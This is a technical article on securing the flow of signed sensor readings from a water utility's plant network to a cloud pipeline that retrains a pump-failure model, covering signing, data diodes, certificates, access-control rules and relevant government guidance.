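The unprotected part has two stretches. The first is between the sensor and the controller, where many sensors send their value as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with no digital message to sign. A person with access to the wiring could connect a device that supplies a steady current and makes the equipment look healthy. The second stretch, between the controller and the gateway, is often a serial cable. In *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out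 that Modbus has no standard security on such cables, which can run for more than 1,000 meters at up to 9,600 bits a second. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that may never become a standard. At that line speed, a 64-byte signature on each two-byte value would not fit.

An attacker may also compromise the controller itself. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, altered the programs on the controllers and hid the damage by replaying recorded normal values. A gateway that signed readings from those controllers would have put valid signatures on the recorded values.

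The utility can still make the gap smaller. It can mount the gateway in the same locked cabinet as the controller, which reduces a kilometer of exposed cable to a meter, and put an alarm on the cabinet door. The gateway can pass on only messages with the expected structure and values, a rule from the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. CISA suggests watching the timing of unsigned traffic, for instance for a device that transmits too often. If the gateway requests readings once a second and gets two replies to a single request, there is probably a second device on the line. None of these measures would have exposed Stuxnet. Later, the utility can replace the controller with one that signs its own readings, which would close the gap on the serial cable but leave the sensor wire unprotected.

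### Why signing comes before encryption

Signing lets a receiver detect false or altered data, while encryption stops outsiders from reading the data. Help Net Security reports that many of the operators CISA interviewed assumed secure communication meant encrypting everything, so they worried about monitoring and troubleshooting. Traffic that is signed but not encrypted avoids that problem because it stays readable.

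CISA's April guide puts signing first because integrity and authentication usually matter more than secrecy in OT. An attacker who changes a pump's outlet pressure reading from 5.2 bar to 2.1 could lead an operator to speed up the pump, whereas an outsider gains little from learning the true value. The guide warns that encryption can add delay and complexity to safety-critical systems. It also describes constantly updating values as less sensitive and often not worth encrypting on devices with little computing power.

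Expired certificates are another reason to sign traffic without encrypting it. With encryption, the two ends must agree on keys before any data can flow, and a strict receiver will refuse if the other end's certificate has expired. The pressure reading then disappears from the operator's screen, even though the pump, sensor and network are all working. If the traffic is signed but readable, the receiver can display the value and log that the certificate has expired. *Secure by Demand* describes this as failing loudly while critical processes continue.

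One objection is that a check that never blocks anything won't stop an attacker. This is a fair criticism of the interim options in *Secure by Demand*, which include "opportunistic" TLS, where two devices use a secure connection if they can and an ordinary one otherwise. An attacker can force them onto the ordinary connection by blocking the secure one. But the receiver can distinguish between kinds of failure. A correct signature with a certificate that expired yesterday is still good evidence of where the data came from, whereas an incorrect signature shows that the data has changed or that another key signed it.

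The training path can also handle failed checks more strictly than the control room does. An operator's screen can show a reading that failed a check, with a warning beside it, while the feature-building job holds the same reading back until someone has investigated it.

Encryption is still necessary on some links. CISA tells operators to require it for data entering or leaving the control network, especially over outside networks such as telephone company links between sites or remote access for vendors. The NCSC calls encryption critical at the network boundary because intercepted traffic can help an attacker work out how to affect the system. If station 7 reports over a cellular network without encryption, an eavesdropper could learn which register holds the pump's speed setting. Passwords and key exchanges need encryption everywhere. The gateway can send its signed batches through the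 encrypted tunnel, and the signatures can still be verified after decryption.

### When keys, clocks and certificates fail

An attacker who copies station 7's private key can sign false readings from anywhere. A security chip prevents copying but not misuse. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, a blog post about specialized key-storage hardware, explains that an attacker who can run code on a machine can also sign with the keys available to it. In one night on the gateway, an intruder could sign many batches with future dates to submit later. The utility therefore has to revoke the certificate and issue a new key even if it has removed the intruder and the chip is intact.

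A stolen key also casts doubt on older data. The gateway writes the time stamp itself, so a thief can sign a new batch with last year's date, and the signature will still be valid. To protect the older data, another machine has to keep its own record of each batch's hash and arrival time. If the key leaked on May 1, the utility can keep the batches recorded before then and discard the rest. Without this record, it might have to distrust everything the gateway ever signed.

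Clock errors cause less obvious failures. A cheap quartz clock typically drifts by about 20 parts per million. If it runs fast at that rate, it gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or more than ten minutes a year. Gateways normally correct this over the network, but a gateway with a dead battery may restart with a date years in the past. It will then refuse to connect to any other machine because their certificates appear not yet valid. An attacker who can set a receiver's clock back could also make it accept an expired certificate.

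Smaller clock errors can affect the model directly. Suppose someone sets the station 7 clock an hour slow after a daylight-saving change. A burst of vibration just before a pump fails at 3 p.m. gets a time stamp just before 2 p.m., while the maintenance log has the correct failure time. The training data then shows an hour more warning than there was. The signatures are still valid and the batch numbers are still in order, but the receiver can find the error by comparing the time stamps with its own clock, since the newest batch should never be an hour old when the link is working.

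With one-year certificates, one of the 20 gateways needs a renewal about every two and a half weeks, and the software should do this automatically. If a certificate expires and the link to the control center requires a valid one, the gateway can't connect to request a replacement, and a technician has to drive to the site. Renewing after eight months leaves four months to notice a failed renewal. *Secure by Demand* points out that even mature IT organizations make mistakes with renewals. According to Help Net Security, operators in many plants manage the field devices while security teams manage the certificates, and neither group is fully responsible for renewal.

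If station 7's certificate expires on a Friday evening and nobody renews it for three days, the feature-building job holds back about 25.9 million readings. The utility can release them after confirming that nothing else went wrong, provided that the gateway kept signing with the same key. Certificates that last 20 years would avoid these incidents, but a missing gateway's certificate would then stay valid for years unless every receiver had an up-to-date revocation list.

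The signing method may also become obsolete within the life of the equipment. A controller bought in 2026 could run for 25 years, and in that time a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use today. The NCSC advises owners to choose protocols that let them change cryptographic algorithms later. The utility would also have to protect its archive, perhaps by re-signing old batches with a new method before anyone can forge the old signatures.

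If lightning destroys the gateway at station 7 on a Sunday, the technician wants the pump's readings back on the operator's screen immediately, but the new gateway has no certificate. The utility can connect it at once for monitoring and keep its readings out of training until the authority has registered it. This is safer than copying the same spare key onto every replacement, which would leave the utility unable to tell one station from another. The utility must also revoke the old certificate, because the discarded gateway may still contain a working key.

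A replaced sensor is easy to miss. If a technician replaces a vibration sensor with one that reads 10% higher, the gateway keeps signing readings under the same sensor name, and every check passes. The model may treat the jump as an early sign of wear unless the technician records the date of the swap and the new calibration.

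## Moving data out of the plant network

The retraining job runs in a cloud provider's data center, so every signed batch has to travel from the historian to a server in the buffer network and then to cloud storage. A connection that carries readings out may also let an attacker in, so both steps need a rule about which side may open the connection.

In the April guide, CISA describes traffic across OT boundaries as mainly one-way, with OT systems pushing data out and owners keeping inbound connections to a minimum. In a push, a machine in the plant opens the connection and sends the data. In a pull, an outside machine opens the connection and requests the data, so the plant's firewall has to accept requests from outside, and the outside machine has to hold a password or key that works in the plant.

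### The route of one batch

Suppose a plant has 20 stations, and the gateway at each one signs a batch of 6,000 readings every minute. If each reading takes 16 bytes for the sensor, time and value, a batch is about 96 kilobytes. Together the stations produce 28,800 batches a day, or about 2.8 gigabytes.

An export program in the control center sends the signed batch as a file instead of querying the historian's table, where rounded values could fail the signature check. The program opens a TLS connection to the buffer server, and both machines prove their identity with certificates from the plant's certificate authority. An enforcement point in front of the buffer server lets the export program add files but not read, change or delete them. The inner firewall, between the control center and the buffer network, allows this connection and blocks any connection that starts in the buffer network.

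Like the gateway, the buffer server then follows the NCSC's January 2026 guidance and accepts only files that match a schema, which describes their expected structure and values. The pump schema could require a station number from 1 to 20, a sensor name from that station's list, and a value within set limits. The utility should base those limits on what the sensor can measure. If it used the range of a healthy pump, the check would reject the readings most important for training the model, those of violent vibration just before a failure.

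A second program, on the buffer server, then opens a TLS connection to a receiving service in the cloud. The program uses an identity from the cloud account's own system, because the utility keeps plant and cloud identities separate. The cloud policy lets this identity create new files in one arrivals folder and do nothing else, so an attacker who took over the buffer server could fill the folder with junk but could not read the archive.

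The receiving service checks the gateway's signature, certificate and batch number. These checks work even if an attacker controls the buffer server, because that server has no key that can sign for station 7. Batches that pass go into main storage, which has its own permissions, and the rest go into a holding folder.

The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for all historian data. The plant sends a one-way copy of its historian data to a second historian in the buffer network, and office systems query that copy through a web interface with strong authentication. Modbus and similar protocols stay on isolated plant networks. Australia's cyber security agency published the guidance, a joint work led by the NCSC, on January 15 (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

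### What an attacker in the cloud could reach

If an attacker has complete control of the utility's cloud account, including every credential in it, how far they can get into the plant depends on how data leaves the plant network.

| Design | Reach into the plant | What the attacker needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query into the historian | The historian, with the cloud job's permissions | A flaw in the historian's software, or a login with too many rights |
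| Historian copy in the buffer network | None directly, only the copy | Control of the copy's server and a way past the inner firewall |
| Message broker to which the plant only pushes | None directly, only the messages in the broker | A plant program that acts on messages from the broker |
| Data diode | None through this link | Another connection into the plant |

A direct query is the worst of the four because an attacker who has the job's genuine identity can cause trouble without a software flaw. They could request three years of readings and slow down the database that operators use for their trend displays. A policy engine could refuse that request, but the attacker could send smaller ones that the policy allows.

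With a copy in the buffer network, those requests no longer reach the plant. But NIST warns that attackers may use services in the buffer network to reach OT. For example, when the export program connects to the buffer server, a compromised server could send a malformed reply that exploits a flaw in the program. Shared administration is probably a bigger risk. If office staff manage the inner firewall with their office accounts, an attacker who steals one of those accounts can add a rule allowing traffic into the plant.

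A message broker is a server that receives messages from some programs and passes them to others, so that the two sides never connect to each other. (The NCSC also uses "brokered connection" for something else, a remote session that an intermediary relays to a plant device.) A broker that keeps one day of messages exposes only that day's readings, far fewer than a full copy of the historian. But even when the plant opens the connection to push data out, a broker using MQTT, a common protocol, can send messages back over it. If the export program also subscribes to a topic for its settings, an attacker who can publish to that topic can reconfigure the program. The broker's rules can forbid the subscription, but if the broker runs in the compromised cloud account, the attacker controls those rules too. The utility would do better to run the broker in its buffer network and use an export program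 that has no code for incoming messages.

A data diode physically prevents traffic from returning to the plant network. The most common type, according to *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of study notes written with AI assistance, is an optical fiber with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. The NCSC points out that nobody can accidentally restore two-way traffic by misconfiguring a device. Diodes also seldom need patches, whereas firewalls need regular firmware upgrades, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021). The computers at either end of the diode still need patches.

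A diode protects only the link it is installed on. IIoT World reports that a count at one industrial site found 139 connections in and out of OT, many of them unknown to the organization, so a diode on one would not protect the other 138. The figure comes from a panel sponsored by OPSWAT, which sells diodes, and a single unnamed site is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The water utility should find all its connections, including the contractor's remote access, before it buys a diode for the historian.

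The NCSC does not expect every operator to have a data diode. For simple cases it suggests a protocol that needs no replies, with network rules to keep the flow one-way, and it reserves hardware controls mainly for high-threat or high-risk sites. It also notes that a diode can keep sending data out if an operator cuts the plant's other links during an attack. The operator would still have an outside copy of the readings taken during that time, though it might need extra checks on whether the values are plausible.

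### Why diodes conflict with zero trust

Zero trust depends on requesting information and checking the response, which requires two-way traffic. To open a TLS connection, for example, the sender transmits an initial message, and the receiver replies with its certificate and the data needed to agree on keys. A data diode carries traffic in only one direction, so the reply never arrives and the connection can't be established.

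The same block on inbound traffic affects most of the other checks. The receiving service can't challenge the export program to prove its identity, and the export program can't confirm that it is sending to the right receiver. A policy engine in the cloud can't approve or refuse a transfer before it leaves the plant. The sender gets no acknowledgments, so it can't detect that a batch was lost. Certificate updates, revocation lists and software patches from outside can't get in either.

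Diode products get around the first problem by splitting the connection in two. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* describes a program on the plant side that answers the sender and passes only the contents over the one-way link. A program on the far side opens a new connection to the destination and forwards none of the replies. The export program therefore gets its acknowledgment from a machine in the plant. If it deletes a batch as soon as the acknowledgment arrives, and the diode then loses the batch, no copy remains in the export queue.

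The split also breaks the chain of identity, because the receiving service can verify that a file came out of the diode but not which machine put it in. Accepting the file because it came out of the diode would mean trusting it based on its network location, which zero trust is supposed to prevent.

### Working without a reply

If the gateway signs each file before it enters the diode, the receiving service can verify which gateway sent it without contacting the plant. This works only if the diode software carries the file unchanged and doesn't unpack and rebuild it. Access checks happen separately on each side. A policy engine inside the plant decides which programs may send files into the diode, and another in the cloud controls access to the receiving service.

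The sender can also encrypt without a reply by using a public key that the receiver supplied in advance. But the two sides can't agree on fresh keys for each session, as they would in TLS, so someone who records the traffic and later steals the receiver's private key could decrypt all of it.

A gap in the batch numbers reveals a missing batch, and a second number, added by the export program, helps locate the loss. If the export numbers have no gap, the batch was lost before it reached the export program. A gap in both suggests a loss at the diode or later. If the link fails completely, no later batch arrives to reveal the gap, so the receiving service also needs an alarm that goes off when a station sends nothing for, say, five minutes. Once a day, the export program can send a signed list of the day's batches, normally 1,440 per station.

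Niedermaier lists repeated sending and forward error correction among the remedies for lost data. Suppose the software splits each batch into ten pieces and the link loses one piece in 1,000 at random. If the software sends each piece once, about 287 batches a day arrive incomplete. Sending each piece twice reduces this to about one batch every three or four days but doubles the traffic. With forward error correction, the software computes three extra pieces so that any ten of the 13 can rebuild the batch, which adds 30% to the traffic. A batch then fails only if four or more pieces are lost, which would happen less than once a century.

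Real losses are rarely that random. If the receiving computer restarts and is down for 20 minutes, it misses 400 batches, along with their extra pieces. The export program should therefore send the whole day's readings again at night. Niedermaier gives 10 megabits a second as the bottom of the range for diodes, and at that speed resending a day's readings would take about 37 minutes. If the export program also keeps batches for 30 days, which takes only about 83 gigabytes of storage, the cloud team can phone the control center with the numbers of any missing batches and ask for them again.

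The remaining remedy is to manage each side separately. The plant's certificate authority is inside the plant, so it can renew the gateways' certificates without outside help and send its public certificates and revocation lists out through the diode with the readings. A satellite receiver can provide the time. Patches are harder to deliver. For security software, CISA's April guide recommends a staging server in the buffer network that downloads updates and pushes them into the plant, but that requires an inbound connection, which undoes the diode's guarantee. Otherwise, a technician has to carry updates in on removable media. CISA recommends checking the updates' digital signatures first and auditing how the media are used, but a diode can still shift some of the risk from the network to USB drives.

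A data diode carries traffic only out of the plant, and no remedy for the missing return channel lets operators detect on their own that the receiver has been compromised. If an attacker takes over the cloud account, the diode will keep sending readings there until someone notifies the control center.

### OT data for AI and the vendors who want it

A one-way link protects the plant, but the data is exposed to new risks once it leaves. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies tell owners to find out where the OT data used for training is stored and to keep it under their own control. Owners should also manage who can view or change the data and understand how AI vendors use it, especially if the vendors have remote, cloud or offshore access. The agencies note that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own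 government's orders, and they advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted AI models.

The December principles treat ordinary readings as more sensitive than CISA's April guide does. They warn that process values can reveal an organization's activities, and that a model trained on them may retain traces of them long after they would otherwise have stopped mattering. Both documents can be right, because one pressure reading from station 7 is almost useless to an attacker, but three years of readings from every station would show when demand peaks and which pumps have no spare. The December principles also warn that gathering operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more targeted attack.

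The agencies recommend that contracts with vendors specify a product's AI features, where its models are hosted, and where the data goes and how the vendor stores it. Owners may not want a vendor to train its own models on their data, so the contract should state whether this is allowed. Owners should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection and when they can switch off its AI features. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet, so a new motor drive in the pump pipeline could send data straight to its manufacturer, bypassing the buffer network and all its checks.

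CISA and its partners prefer that data leave the plant through a push or a broker, without giving the AI system lasting access to OT. They recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers for data going to business networks. They also suggest sending only the features or summaries that the model needs. For the utility, that would mean sending hourly averages instead of raw readings, so someone who broke into the cloud system would get far less data.

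This advice conflicts with the signature checks, because the gateways sign only raw readings. If the utility moved the feature-building job into the plant, the cloud side could no longer check the raw batches itself. Engineers would also need to ask the plant to compute any new feature they wanted to try on old data. Exporting the raw readings is probably better while the utility is developing its model. Once the features have settled, it could reasonably switch to summaries.

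The NCSC's January guidance has less on AI and more on the connection itself. It recommends a written business case for each connection, covering its purpose and benefits, the acceptable risk, the effects of a compromise, any new dependencies and the senior person who owns the risk. Naming that person would help with connections like the ones in the OPSWAT panel's example, since a link set up for a monthly report can become part of an AI pipeline without review. Neither document is binding. The NCSC describes its principles as goals, and the December document states that it imposes no requirements.

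### Sending model outputs back

The pump-failure model estimates each pump's chance of failure, such as 30% within a month. The simplest way to use the estimate is to send it to the maintenance planner's office computer, which needs no return path, and have the planner send a technician to inspect the pump.

The utility may later want to show the estimates on the operators' screens, or have the system slow down a pump that looks likely to fail. Either would require data to enter the plant, which needs separate approval because the risks differ from those of the outbound link. An error in the outbound readings damages a model, while a malformed inbound message could exploit a flaw in the control center's software. If inbound messages can change a pump's speed, an attacker who has altered the training data could affect the water supply without breaking into the plant.

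A return path also changes the training data. If the system slows pumps that the model rates as risky, some of them will last longer, and next month's readings will show high vibration followed by no failure. The model may then learn that vibration is less dangerous than it is.

CISA and its partners want new connection paths to go through approval and the existing buffer network or jump host. They also advise limiting how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and keeping a way to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. The NCSC goes further and advises giving analytics systems no direct control over OT.

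Adding a second diode that points inward doesn't solve the problem. The NCSC calls this arrangement an anti-pattern because incoming content can still exploit the software that processes it on the trusted side. For a riskier link, it describes a cross-domain solution, a set of controls for one specific data flow, in which hardware checks the structure of untrusted content before any software reads it. The pump estimates would suit this well because each message could have a fixed length and contain only a pump number, a probability between 0 and 1 and a date. The control center could display each estimate with no permission to write to any controller, and remove it after a week if no newer one arrives.

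Even with no return path, the model influences the plant through the planner. If altered data causes the model to rate a failing pump as healthy, the planner may postpone the inspection without any traffic entering the plant network for a firewall or diode to block.

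## Deciding who and what may read or change the training data

Once the receiving service has moved a batch into the cloud archive, the plant's firewalls no longer protect it. The utility's analysts, its cloud jobs and perhaps a consultant have reason to read the archive, but few have reason to change it. Deciding who may do what is called authorization, which *A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) defines as granting or denying access rights to a user, program or process.

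The simplest method is a list on each file of the people and programs that may open it. Roy and colleagues point out that such lists are hard to maintain, because someone has to update them whenever a person joins, leaves or changes duties. Roles reduce this work by giving permissions to a job function, such as "data analyst". But a role can't easily express a permission that depends on the condition of the data. For example, the retraining job should read station 7's features only in weeks when they have passed their checks, so someone would have to edit its role every week.

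### Rules that depend on labels

Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by comparing facts about the requester with facts about the data. Each dataset has labels, which at the water utility could be its site, sensitivity (from 1 for harmless to 3 for restricted), quality status (draft, held or approved) and permitted uses, such as "pump-failure model".

A request has four parts: the requester *s*, the data *d*, the action *a* and the context *c*, which includes the time. A rule is a set of conditions on these four, all of which must be true:

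allow(s, d, a, c) = k₁ ∧ k₂ ∧ … ∧ kₙ

Each *k* is one condition, and ∧ means "and". A policy usually contains several rules. The policy engine grants a request if at least one rule is true and refuses all others, including any that nobody anticipated when writing the policy.

Suppose the feature-building job writes one file per station per day. A week then has 140 files, each with 2,400 hourly averages. The rule for the weekly retraining job could have seven conditions:

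1. The requester is the pump-retraining job, running software on the approved list.
2. The action is "read".
3. The data is a feature file from the last full week.
4. Its quality status is "approved".
5. Its permitted uses include the pump-failure model.
6. Its sensitivity is no higher than the job's clearance, here 2.
7. The time is between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. on a Sunday.

At 2 a.m. the job requests 138 files that meet every condition, and the engine grants the request. The job then requests the other two, station 7's files for Friday and Saturday. Both have the status "held" because the gateway's certificate expired on Friday evening, so they fail condition 4 and the engine refuses the request. The model trains without their 4,800 averages, about 1.4% of the week's data.

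An intruder might take over the job while it is running and try to change the label on those two files to "approved". The identity, the time and the software that the platform checked at the start would still be in order, but the engine would refuse because the action is not "read".

The size of the labeled unit matters because, with one label for the whole week, a single expired certificate would have blocked all 336,000 averages. The utility should also monitor which readings the rule excludes, because the gaps may not be random. A station with power problems might lose its gateway and strain its pumps in the same week, and the training data would then lack some of the most important readings.

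Labels need protection of their own, since anyone who can edit them can get around the rule. One method is to sign the label together with a hash of the file. An attacker then can't move an "approved" label from a good file to a bad one.

### How a job proves what it is

Condition 1 depends on the job proving its identity, but a job can't type a password or carry a hardware token. Many teams therefore save a storage key in the job's settings. The key usually works for years, from any machine, and copies end up in code repositories and log files and on old laptops.

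Workload identity replaces the saved key. The cloud platform starts the retraining job, so it can identify the program and give it a signed token containing the job's name, a hash of its software and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The job presents the token to the policy administrator, which checks the platform's signature and, if the rule allows, returns a storage credential for the week's features. If training takes longer than an hour, the platform issues another token. With one token per weekly run, the tokens are valid for a total of 52 hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a saved key.

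The token doesn't help if the attacker controls the running job, because the job can still request new tokens. It also doesn't help if the attacker can change the job's code and get the new version onto the approved list. The utility therefore has to treat changes to the code as seriously as changes to the data.

Short-lived credentials also give little protection if their permissions are too broad, and the permissions of pipeline jobs tend to grow. When a job fails because it can't read a folder, an engineer may give it access to the whole archive, and nobody removes that access later. Teams also often run every step under one account, which then needs every step's permissions. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (Agarwal and Ranjan, 2026) describes the same weakness in the automated systems that build and release software. These systems are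 valuable targets because they need high privileges to change live services.

Agarwal and Ranjan give the example of CircleCI, a company that runs software build systems for other firms. After disclosing a breach in January 2023, it told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. Agarwal and Ranjan recommend short-lived credentials, minimal privileges for each build machine and separate duties for each stage. The paper is about software releases, and much of its evidence comes from vendors, but its reasoning applies to data pipelines with little change.

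### Four separate rights

The utility can divide the work on training data into four rights and give each one to a different workload identity.

| Right | Holder | Can read | Can write | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add raw data | Receiving service | Arrivals folder | New files in the raw archive | Store false batches, which lack a valid gateway signature |
| Transform | Feature-building job | Raw archive | New draft features | Produce false features that still need approval |
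| Approve | Approval service | Draft features and the evidence behind them | Quality labels | Approve bad features, but not create or alter any |
| Train | Retraining job | Approved features | New candidate models | Produce a bad model and read a week of features |

If one account held all four rights, an attacker who stole it could write false features, approve them and train on them in a few minutes. When each right belongs to a different account, the attacker has to steal two accounts or get false features past the approval service. None of the four accounts can overwrite or delete files, and the utility can reserve deletion for two people acting together.

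The Biba model, described in *Zero Trust Implementation in the Emerging Technologies Era* (Weinberg and Cohen, 2024), protects the integrity of data, whereas most access models protect secrets and so concentrate on who may read. Under its "no write up" rule, programs at a low level of integrity can't alter data at a higher level. Under "no read down", programs at a high level can't read data from a lower one. An analyst's spreadsheet, for example, could not overwrite approved features, and the retraining job could not read the spreadsheet.

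Applied strictly, Biba would also stop the pipeline, because approved features ultimately come from raw readings at a lower level. The approval service is a deliberate exception, the only place where data can move up. Weinberg and Cohen acknowledge that such models are hard to enforce because many situations fall into grey zones. The analyst's correction of station 3's timestamps is one such case. It is probably sensible to let the analyst submit the repaired file as a new draft for a second person to approve.

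A small utility may have only two engineers to manage all of this. Giving each program its own identity still helps, because most thefts involve a program's credential or one person's account. The weak point is the policy, because an engineer who can edit it alone can grant any of the four rights to anyone. Each policy change should therefore require both engineers to approve it.

### The NSA's guidance on data

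The NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Data Pillar* (2024) is the main US government guidance on attaching access control to data. The agency wrote it for national security systems, the defense department and defense contractors, as one of seven reports on parts ("pillars") of zero trust. It opens with the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Attackers started from one vulnerable server, found login credentials, and went through 51 databases in 76 days, taking the records of 148 million people.

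The sheet describes seven capabilities and four stages of maturity for each. An organization starts with a catalog that records what data exists, who owns it and which rules apply, but doesn't contain the data itself. Data governance then defines the labels and the sharing rules. Staff first apply the labels by hand, and software takes over later because people can't label accurately at scale. Monitoring tracks who opens, shares, transforms and uses each dataset.

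Encryption comes with rights management, which limits what a person can do with an open file, such as editing, forwarding or printing it. Data loss prevention tools detect and block the leaking or destruction of data. The NSA advises running them in monitor-only mode until the organization knows what normal use looks like. The last capability, access control, uses the labels and the properties of the user, device or program to decide whether to allow each request.

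The water utility could skip some of the stages. Its pipeline already has the site and date of every file, so software can apply those labels from the first day. A person has to decide on sensitivity and permitted use, but can do so once for each type of sensor. Rights management would matter little for a retraining job, which never prints or forwards anything, but it could limit what a consultant does with an exported file.

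The sheet is mainly about theft. It lists unauthorized alteration as a risk but does not cover data altered to mislead a model. The NSA followed up on that subject in *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint sheet with CISA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. It covers the data used to train and operate AI systems and the integrity problems that can arise at each stage of development. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to operators of critical infrastructure, a group that includes water utilities.

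Other guidance now describes the general method. The NSA completed its series of pillar reports in July 2024. The CIO Council's *Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024), written for federal agencies, followed in October and has chapters on access control and on monitoring. In January 2026 the NSA began to publish step-by-step implementation guidelines. According to the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), Phase One has 36 activities and Phase Two has 41, and guidelines for the advanced phases "may be developed at a later date". The NSA (2026) put the published phases on a single website in May.

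The NSA's *Data Pillar* page calls an accurate data inventory a foundation for many other activities, and it doesn't schedule the first round of manual labeling until Phase Two. Large organizations with millions of unlabeled documents may need that long, but the utility has one pipeline and can label files as it creates them.

### Encryption keys and trusted hardware

A storage service can apply a rule only to the files it holds, not to a copy on someone's laptop. Encryption can protect the copy too, since the laptop's owner can't read it without the key. At the NSA's advanced stage, software encrypts stored data automatically according to its labels.

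The usual method is envelope encryption, which Roy and colleagues describe as encrypting data with one key and encrypting that key with another. The utility could encrypt each station's raw readings for each day with a separate data key, and encrypt all the data keys with a master key that never leaves a key service. To open a file, a job sends the encrypted data key to the service. The service applies the same rule as the policy engine and returns the decrypted data key only if the request satisfies that rule.

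Three years of readings would have 21,900 data keys. To replace the master key, the utility would only have to re-encrypt those short keys, not the 3 terabytes of readings. Replacing the master key would not lock out an attacker who had already obtained some data keys, so the files encrypted with those keys would need new ones. Destroying a data key makes every copy of the file encrypted with it unreadable, including copies the utility has forgotten about.

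The job still has to decrypt the data to use it, and a cloud administrator or an intruder on the same machine might then read or change it in memory. Some processors can keep a job's memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. When the job starts, a process called remote attestation begins, in which the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. The key service then checks the signature, compares the hash with the approved list and releases the data key only if both checks pass.

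Hiding pump data from the cloud provider is probably a minor benefit. Attestation is more useful for the feature-building job, which signs values that no gateway has seen. The key service could release the signing key only to the approved version of that job, so an altered version would not receive it. According to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025), the joint sheet recommends trusted infrastructure alongside digital signatures and records of data's origin.

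Attestation identifies the program but can't show that the program is correct, and each software update changes the hash, so somebody has to approve the new one. The hardware can also be compromised. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract the attestation keys from Intel's SGX processors. A utility with a weekly job and a small staff should separate its four rights first, because that costs little and stops more than attestation does.

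### Approval across two identity systems

The utility needs to coordinate access decisions across the plant and the cloud even though their identity systems stay separate. If a plant uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, CISA wants it fully separate from the office's Active Directory. A plant engineer who also works on the cloud data therefore needs two accounts, and the utility has to close both when the engineer leaves.

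This creates a problem for approvals. Only someone at the plant would know, for example, that technicians were testing the pump at station 12 on Tuesday and that its readings should stay out of training. If an engineer there logs in to the cloud with a plant account, the cloud has to accept every login that the plant's server approves. An attacker who controlled that server could then log in to the cloud as anyone.

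The engineer can approve a dataset without a cloud account or session by signing a short file with a plant key. The file identifies the dataset by its hash, gives its labels and permitted uses, and has a number and an expiry date. It leaves the plant by the same route as the readings, even if that route passes through a data diode. The cloud's policy engine can check the signature with its copy of the plant authority's public key and then treat the file's contents as facts about that dataset.

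An attacker who took over every cloud account could not forge the plant's approval but could make the cloud's software ignore it. Stealing the engineer's key would let an attacker approve bad data but not open the archive. To withdraw an approval, the engineer signs a second statement with a higher number. If that statement gets lost on a one-way link, the cloud will keep using the old approval until it expires, so approvals should expire quickly, perhaps after two weeks.

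### A test with simulated industrial devices

Few researchers have measured how much overhead context-aware access control adds on industrial networks. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Strasbourg, *Building a Secure and Scalable Distributed Network using Blockchain and Zero Trust*, Stodt (2025) built a system that adjusts access as the risk changes and tested it on a small simulated network.

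The system gives each user or device a risk score, a weighted sum of four numbers: the detector's confidence that an attack is under way, the severity of that type of attack, the importance of the network segment, and the device's past anomalies. A score below 0.4 is normal. From 0.4 the device is on alert, from 0.6 it is high-risk, and from 0.8 the system quarantines it. Access rules refer to these states. For example, one rule in the thesis denies full access to any high-risk device.

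Suppose station 7's gateway scores 0.9 for confidence, 0.7 for severity, 0.8 for importance and 0.2 for past anomalies. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.74, which is high-risk. If the utility instead gave past anomalies a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the total would be 0.56, and the same gateway would only be on alert. Stodt set the weights and thresholds by hand and lists this as a limitation. The formula for past anomalies is also flawed because it can produce values below 0 or above 1. A device with a clean record could get a negative value, which would lower its total during an attack.

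The test network had eight virtual machines. Four ran the access system, one was a server, and three imitated a user's device and two industrial sensors. The system blocked an attempt to use a stolen password from an unfamiliar address and a user's attempt to reach a forbidden device. When one sensor flooded the server with more than 30 requests in ten seconds, the system detected the attack and moved to the high-risk state.

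Stodt reports an average delay of about 45 milliseconds without the checks and up to 141 milliseconds with them, but the axis on the chart of these results ends at 20 milliseconds, so either the text or the chart is wrong. In a separate set of runs, the delay was 120 to 130 milliseconds in normal operation and 210 to 249 during the flood. Processor use was 1.5% to 7% without the checks and 16% to 26.4% with them. Packet loss with the checks was 2.1% to 3.4% even in normal operation, and the thesis gives no figure without them.

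An extra tenth of a second would make no difference to a weekly training job, and the system checks sessions only when they start or when something looks wrong, not on every packet. The results are less informative about real plants because the test machines were far more powerful than a pump controller and the network did not use industrial protocols such as OPC UA. The measurements covered speed and load, but not how often the score would block a legitimate device. For the training pipeline, the utility could add the risk state to the seven conditions in its rule.

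### When the controls fail

Every access decision depends on the policy service, so the utility has to decide what happens when the service is down. On June 12, 2025, a policy update with blank fields crashed the part of Google Cloud that checks requests against policy. The faulty update spread to Google's regions worldwide within seconds, and many services failed for hours. Google said it would redesign the component to fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks.

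Failing open makes sense for a cloud provider whose customers need their services running, and for an operator who needs to see a pump's pressure. Training should fail closed, because a late model does little harm and new batches can wait in the arrivals folder. But under condition 7, if the service is down from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. on Sunday, the job misses its only window and the model goes a week without an update. The utility should add a second window on Monday.

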